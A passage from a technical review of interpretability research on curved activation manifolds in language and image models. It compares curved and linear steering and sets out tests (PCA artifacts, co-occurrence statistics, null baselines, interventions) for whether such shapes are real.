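| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned method gave the target answer a higher probability in every task. Its outputs were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages, probably because the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum of 1 for any two distributions that do not overlap. If the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the age 36 is about as far from 40 as from 91, and the shortest path need not pass through the ages in between. The learned path produced only 14% of the intermediate ages as top answers, against 95% for the spline. In the Mountain Car test,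 Wurgaft and colleagues also found that following the unrestricted Hellinger path pulled activations off the manifold.

The higher target probabilities may come mostly from replacing the full activation, with curvature contributing little. Oozeer and colleagues trained other autoencoders on the 64 components alone, and none of them steered better than the straight line. Testing this explanation requires a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions, which they leave for later work.

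To check the autoencoder in the weekday case, they computed the effect of each step on the output exactly, which took about six times as much computation. The path found this way differed from the one found with the autoencoder by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The autoencoder may have learned the right metric, but both searches began at the chord, so the paths would also agree if neither had moved far from it.

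### Distance at the softmax layer

At the last layer of a language model, no one has to learn the link between activations and outputs, because a formula gives it. The softmax function turns an activation λ into the probability of each token y:

P(y) = exp(λ·γ_y − A(λ))

where γ_y is the model's output vector for that token and A(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, measure how far apart two activations are by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their output distributions. For the distributions P₀ and P, it is the average of log(P₀(y)/P(y)) over tokens drawn from P₀.

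This measure gives each activation a second set of coordinates φ(λ), the average of the output vectors γ_y weighted by their probabilities. A straight line in one set of coordinates is generally curved in the other, so the two lines combine the endpoint distributions P₀ and P₁ differently. Halfway along the line in λ, the output is proportional to √(P₀P₁), which favours tokens that are likely at both endpoints. Halfway along the line in φ, the output is the average of P₀ and P₁. Park and colleagues show this in an image–text model by interpolating between "a black dog" and "a white dog". The midpoint in λ favours a picture of a black-and-white dog, while the midpoint in φ keeps pictures that match either phrase.

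The formula also applies to the linear steering in *The Shape of Beliefs*. For two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, √(P₀P₁) is proportional to a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. An average of the two distributions, by contrast, would have two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. If the model's outputs were exactly normal and its last layer followed the softmax formula alone, linear steering would have worked perfectly. The widening must therefore come from departures from these conditions, such as overly high tail probabilities.

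For steering, Park and colleagues start from a linear probe β that detects a concept. Ordinary steering adds tβ to λ. Their dual steering adds tβ to φ(λ). The reason follows from a short calculation. Suppose the probe's reading β·λ has to reach some level c while the output distribution changes as little as possible from that of the original activation λ₀. The divergence to minimise is

D(λ) = A(λ) − λ·φ(λ₀) + constant

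and its gradient is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum under the constraint, the gradient must be a multiple of β, so

φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Suppose a model completes "He is my" with "father" or "friend", and we want to make the subject female. Steering would ideally move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. Park and colleagues prove that dual steering comes as close to this as possible, if the concept can vary independently of everything else and the probe is accurate.

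Not every value of φ corresponds to an activation, so the method takes small steps in λ. Each step solves

(C + αI)v = β

for the direction v, where C is the covariance of the output vectors under the current probabilities and α is a small number that keeps the equation solvable.

The team tested dual steering on the language model Gemma 3 4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP 2. One test aimed to change the verb after "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" from forms such as "maintain" to forms such as "maintains". Ordinary steering temporarily gave much of the probability to the word "to", while dual steering moved it directly between the verb forms. In MetaCLIP 2, ordinary steering from cats to dogs temporarily made a picture with both animals the top result. Across concepts, dual steering disturbed unrelated outputs less, though the evidence for this is mostly plotted averages.

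Ordinary steering sometimes preserved them almost as well, especially when the steering vector was the difference between average activations and most of the probability was already on the relevant pairs of words. The theory also applies only at the softmax layer, but most steering is done in earlier layers.

### Steering an image generator inside a block

A block-sparse featurizer can supply the manifold without labelled values. Fel and colleagues use this to steer SDXL inside a single block. The block gives them a small subspace, but they still need a route through the points in it, so they use a Kohonen map, a grid of reference points that training pulls towards the data while keeping neighbours on the grid close together. The grid bends to fit the data, so moving from one grid point to the next should stay near coordinates that the model uses.

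Fel and colleagues report a variety of manifolds in SDXL along which they could steer generation, but the result is qualitative. Readers can see from the generated images whether a change is gradual and recognisable, but showing that steering along the curve works better than steering in a straight line would require a measured comparison.

### When a straight vector or a prompt is enough

Linear steering needs only two average activations. The line and the spline both start and end at these averages, so for many purposes the path between them does not matter. To make the model answer "Friday", for example, one can simply insert the average activation for Friday. Following the curve can help only with stopping partway or passing through intermediate values in order.

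The measured benefit depends on the comparison. Wurgaft and colleagues found outputs 2.6 to 3.0 times closer to normal in their four tasks, but the two methods used different edits. When Oozeer and colleagues limited both methods to the same 64 components, the spline's distance from normal outputs was 11% lower for letters, about equal for weekdays, 3% higher for months and 10% higher for ages. The weekday result is weak evidence, because only 29% of the paths ended with the target as the top answer. All the paths for months and ages did, but following the curve still did not make the outputs more natural. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

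The spline led the model through nearly all the intermediate ages, so it may be worth the effort for someone who wants to set an age precisely. The evidence for using curvature is weakest for tone in open-ended text, where curveball steering did worse than a straight vector about as often as it did better, and kernel PCA adds computation for every token. Steering with a curved representation also doesn't always keep activations on it. Modell had some success shifting release years by adding vectors a hundred times the size of the fitted manifold's points.

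Wurgaft and colleagues did not compare manifold steering with prompting. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, prompting beat steering towards centroids overall. Prompting would also be hard to beat on calendar questions, since asking about a different day changes the answer without access to the model's activations. Manifold steering would be more useful for concepts that are hard to control by prompting. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as candidates, but have not yet tested whether any of them has a manifold.

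## Telling a real manifold from an artifact

A circle or curve can appear in a plot of activations even if the model has not built a special structure for the concept. Principal component analysis tends to produce smooth curves whenever neighbouring values of a concept have more similar activations than distant ones, and the statistics of ordinary text create this pattern for many concepts.

### Why seven similar weekdays form a circle

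Number the weekdays from 0 to 6. Suppose, for illustration, that the dot product of two days' activations depends only on how far apart the days are: 1 for a day with itself, 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 for days two apart and 1/8 for days three apart. These similarities fill a 7 × 7 matrix whose first row is

1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

Each row of the matrix after the first is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. This makes the matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors, which give the coordinates that PCA plots, are waves.

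To see why, multiply the matrix by the wave cos(2πkj/7), where j is the day and k is a whole number of cycles per week. If c(m) is the similarity of days m apart, entry i of the result is

Σ c(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/7), summed over m from −3 to 3

Expanding the cosine gives a term in cos(2πki/7) and a term in sin(2πki/7). The sine term cancels because c(m) = c(−m), which leaves the original wave multiplied by

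λ_k = 1 + cos(2πk/7) + ½ cos(4πk/7) + ¼ cos(6πk/7)

The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. The eigenvalues are 1.29 for k = 1, 0.48 for k = 2 and 0.36 for k = 3. The k = 0 wave is the average, which PCA subtracts. The first pair accounts for 60.6% of the variance, and plotting it puts the days on a perfect circle in calendar order. The second pair accounts for 22.7%, and in its plot the days go around the circle twice a week.

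The only facts about the week that this calculation uses are that similarity falls with distance and that Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday. If every pair of different days were equally similar, the three eigenvalues would be equal and PCA would not favor the circle. The circle is therefore evidence about which days the model represents as similar, but not about how it uses those representations.

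### Horseshoes and random walks

Sequences with two ends, such as years, tend to produce an arch, which statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explained this shape using 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They measured how often each pair of members disagreed, d, and converted it to 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d for similar members but grows more slowly for dissimilar ones. When they applied multidimensional scaling to the converted values, the members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

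In their model, the members are evenly spaced on a line. Exact distances would reproduce that line, but the converted distances bend it. The member at 0.5 is 0.39 from each of the members at 0 and 1, which are 0.63 from each other. Because 0.39 + 0.39 is more than 0.63, the middle member has to lie off the line between the other two. The order along a horseshoe can therefore be correct even when the bend comes from how similarity was measured.

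PCA of activations can show a simple curve when the points have no simple shape, although it cannot bend a straight line because it is a projection. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) gives an extreme case. Each point of a random walk is the previous point plus a random step, and in 10,000 dimensions the steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The k-th principal component of a walk with n steps still follows cos(πkt/n), where t is the step number. Since cos 2a = 2cos² a − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which looks like a horseshoe. A simulation with 1,000 steps matched the formula closely.

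The variance of these components falls as 1/k², so the first two account for about 76% of the total and the first six for about 91%. Six components accounted for 95% of the variance of Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve. A high share of variance in a few components is therefore weak evidence of a low-dimensional curve, and the interventions are stronger evidence for Haiku's.

Neuroscientists have met the same problem in brain recordings. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss work by Shinn showing that PCA turns smooth signals into oscillations, and warn that very different datasets can share the same principal components. PCA can also make a single underlying quantity look like several. In an example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron carries the same bell-shaped signal with a slightly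 different delay, and PCA returns extra components that resemble the signal's derivatives.

A concept whose values have a natural order may not produce an ordered curve, as Bassi and Tomar found for the size of numbers. A clean curve at least shows that similarities between the model's activations follow the order of the values.

### Circles inherited from text

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such similarities to how often words appear near each other. They counted pairs among 25,000 words in English Wikipedia and compared each count with chance:

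M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

Here P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j together, and P_i is the overall frequency of word i. A pair that occurs together as often as chance predicts gets 0, and a pair that occurs twice as often gets 2/3. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of M.

For months, M depends mainly on the number of months between two words and falls roughly exponentially as that number grows. The matrix is then close to circulant, and the month vectors form a loop for the same reason as the weekdays. For years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples from the faster waves. Both predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "In the year 1776". The curve for years in the word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia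 covers those years so heavily that they no longer follow the general pattern. The proofs apply only to word embeddings, so the match in Gemma is empirical.

Karkada and colleagues removed the direct link between months by setting M to zero for every pair of months, as if months occurred together only by chance. The months still formed a circle in the right order in 1,000-dimensional embeddings, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons and carry the same information. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

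Some of the structure in Gemma's activations came from tokenization rather than meaning. Gemma tokenizes years digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. The leading component for US states separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest, and the team left it out of the plots. An unsupervised method could easily return such a component as part of a manifold.

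*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a small autoencoder, which had to compress and rebuild a list of which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle both in the data and in the autoencoder's weights. The overlap between vectors in this arrangement is useful, although the usual account of superposition treats such overlap only as noise. The vector for "December" points partly towards "Christmas", so the presence of one word helps to reconstruct the other.

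The circle also depended on the number of latents in the autoencoder. With more latents, the months moved towards perpendicular directions and no longer formed a circle, while Roman numerals, which were rarer or differently correlated, still formed an ordered shape. A large model might therefore lack a shape that a smaller one has, even if both encode the calendar equally well.

### When a task creates the shape

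Statistics of this kind cannot explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition form circles even though their training data contain no correlations between the numbers. To account for this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding features. A presence-coding feature records whether something occurs, such as the word "December", and an arrangement of such features reflects which ones occur together. A value-coding feature records a quantity the model needs for a calculation, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle.

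A small network was trained to give the relative position of two US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not produce a map. A linear probe still predicted the coordinates of cities left out of its training data with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the activations along the coordinate directions, and replacing the rest with their averages, lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing the coordinate directions lowered it to 22.4%.

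Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrence pattern. This is hard to apply in a language model, because December and January are neighbours both in text and in calendar calculations. The circle of months could come from either source, or it could come from text first and acquire a use later. Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions by ordinary addition, which suggests that, at least for this task, the circle is mostly inherited from text. The circle still correctly describes the activations, and the model may use it elsewhere, but no special computation is needed to explain why it exists.

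### The manifold hypothesis for token embeddings

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) also presents direct evidence against smooth manifolds in the fixed vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The test counts the tokens within a distance r of a chosen token. If the tokens are spread evenly over a manifold of dimension D, the count grows as r^D, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 4 on a surface and by 8 in a solid. Plotting the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r then gives a straight line with slope D. If the slope changes significantly at some radius, the test rejects the hypothesis that the tokens around the chosen one lie on a smooth, gently curved manifold.

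The weaker fibre bundle hypothesis allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it does for a thick sheet, which looks three-dimensional up close and two-dimensional from further away. The test rejects this hypothesis only if the slope rises.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected, small radius | Fibre bundle rejected, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
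| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The rejections affect roughly one token in 700 to 1,000, many of them word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. A failure to reject does not establish smoothness for the other tokens. The variation in dimension is a stronger objection to a single manifold. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in Mistral 7B the small-radius estimate of dimension was 9 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 220 or more for another quarter.

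These results are evidence against a single smooth surface containing the whole vocabulary, but the additive mixture of manifolds does not require one. The months can lie on a loop even if the neighbourhood of some word fragment is irregular. The test also did not cover contextual activations, in which the same token has different vectors in different sentences.

Robinson and colleagues argue that context does not permanently remove the irregularities. They prove that almost any transformer carries the embeddings' irregularities into its output if the embeddings fit inside a manifold of low enough dimension and one collects enough output tokens. By their small-radius estimates, Mistral 7B meets the condition with 97 tokens, while GPT-2 and Llemma 7B do not meet it at all. But "almost any" refers to all possible transformers, and the exceptions could include the trained ones. The theorem also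 concerns many output positions taken together, so it does not rule out a smooth curve for years at one layer and one position.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, takes the opposite view of contextual activations. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the activations had an intrinsic dimension of 1% to 3% of the number of available dimensions, and their curvature was consistent with a smooth manifold. This is suggestive, but separate clusters or several crossing surfaces can also have a low intrinsic dimension. Applying the counting test to contextual activations would be more direct, but it would need a concept with many values. The seven days of the week, for example, are too few to estimate a slope.

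### Questions that activations cannot settle

Some ambiguities would remain even with unlimited, noiseless data. The axes inside a block are arbitrary, and sometimes the exact shape is too. The usual form of word2vec learns one vector w for each word and another vector w′ for each context, and its predictions depend only on the dot products w·w′. Doubling every w along one axis and halving every w′ along the same axis leaves all the predictions unchanged but turns a circle of months into an ellipse. Karkada and colleagues get a definite shape only by assuming a particular starting point for training. Such stretching changes angles and distances but preserves the order of the months around the loop.

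The number of manifolds can be ambiguous as well. Let θ represent the time of day and φ the time of year, and suppose that the activation is

(cos θ, sin θ, cos φ, sin φ)

The combinations of the two times form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. It can be described exactly either as a single manifold with an intrinsic dimension of two and a span dimension of four, or as the sum of two circles. A block-sparse featurizer with two directions per block needs two blocks to represent the torus. With four directions per block it can use just one, and its penalty on active blocks favours this if the two times usually occur together. In that case, the researcher's choice of block size determines whether the featurizer finds one manifold or two.

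The torus reduces to two circles under Engels and colleagues' criterion if the angles are statistically independent. If φ always equals 2θ, the points instead trace a single closed curve, and the circles are two harmonics of one concept. Most real pairs of concepts lie between these cases. The same ambiguity arises in number representations, where the circles with periods of 10 and 100 could be two parts of one number or separate concepts for the last digit and the last two digits.

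Concepts that always occur together are harder still. If p never appears without q, then

p + q = (p + v) + (q − v)

for any fixed vector v, so the activations do not determine which concept v belongs to. If the value of p also determines that of q, their sum is a single manifold, and joint firing gives no basis for dividing it. Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features sometimes merge into one in toy networks, in which case the network has no separate representations to find. Researchers can check by constructing inputs that break the connection. For release dates and musical style, for example, they could use new songs in an old style.

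### Null baselines

A null baseline repeats the analysis on data that lack the claimed structure. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses shuffled labels for this. Its linear probes separated short-term from long-term choices with roughly 80% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50% in all 36 layers. The study concludes that the signal is a learned property of the temporal concept.

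The shuffled-label control is not enough to support that conclusion. It mainly rules out leaks between the training and test data. Shuffled labels carry no information about unseen examples, so a probe that only recognised certain words would also fall to chance. In one of the study's two datasets, differences in vocabulary already separated the choices at layer 0. In the other, PCA did not show the temporal concept even though a probe reached 99.2%, so the absence of a visible shape is also weak evidence that a concept is absent.

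The baseline for a curve should preserve every property except the one being tested. A random walk with realistic step sizes would test whether the curve is more than a chain of similar neighbours. A curve predicted from co-occurrence would test whether the observed curve reflects more than the text's co-occurrence statistics. The Fourier baseline for InceptionV1's curve manifold tests only whether noise could have produced the higher harmonics.

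### Held-out values

Testing a fit on held-out values guards against a flexible method producing whatever shape matches the labels. Karkada and colleagues fitted probes to 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on 60 others. Probes that could use more principal components fitted their training years better. With 60 components the fit was perfect, but the error on the other years peaked.

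A probe's success on values left entirely out of the fit, as with the unseen cities, does not show that the model uses the shape. A probe can also predict unseen years from word embeddings, which are a table of vectors that computes nothing.

### Repeating the training

Retraining the featurizer from a different random seed tests whether a shape was an accident of one run. The comparison has to be between subspaces or reconstructed points, because individual atoms, and even the number of blocks a concept fills, can vary with the seed.

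Agreement between runs does not rule out an error that the method makes every time. PCA has no random seed, so it returns the same horseshoe from the same random walk on every run. Similar shapes in different language models are also weaker evidence than they seem, because models trained on similar text learn similar statistics.

### Causal intervention

Only an intervention can show that the model uses a manifold that a method has found. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B's activations gradually between the average activations for different values of a concept. The model's answers changed smoothly when it named colours from their numerical codes and when it described temperatures in words. The researchers take this as evidence that these manifolds are more than geometric artifacts.

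This rules out a subspace that the model ignores, but not every other explanation of the shape, such as separate clusters. To test the shape, researchers must move activations to positions between known values and compare the result with equally large moves in other directions. Gupta and colleagues did this for weekdays and found that moving to the supposed positions between days had almost no effect. The steering experiments in other domains gave mixed results on whether following the curve helps.

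A failed intervention does not prove that a manifold is an artifact, since the model may already have copied the information to another token. If the intervention succeeds, the manifold may still have a statistical origin, because a model can learn a circle from word frequencies and then use it.

### The missing answer key

Synthetic data avoid most of these difficulties because the researcher knows the true manifolds. Rendered scenes are less helpful because the researcher can set the position of the sun but doesn't know how the network represents it.

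Language is harder than images because changing one value usually changes other things too, such as the number of tokens or a word's other meanings. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a sentence or knows what vector each should contribute. Tasks such as counting characters or adding numbers come closest to having a known answer, because the researcher can calculate the correct value for every prompt.

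Prieto and colleagues propose their bag-of-words autoencoder as a benchmark for SAEs because it combines the correlations of real text with a known direction for every word. It could show when a method reports a continuous concept where there are only correlated words. But its features are only present or absent, so testing whether a method recovers a continuous feature would require adding quantities such as dates or temperatures to the input.
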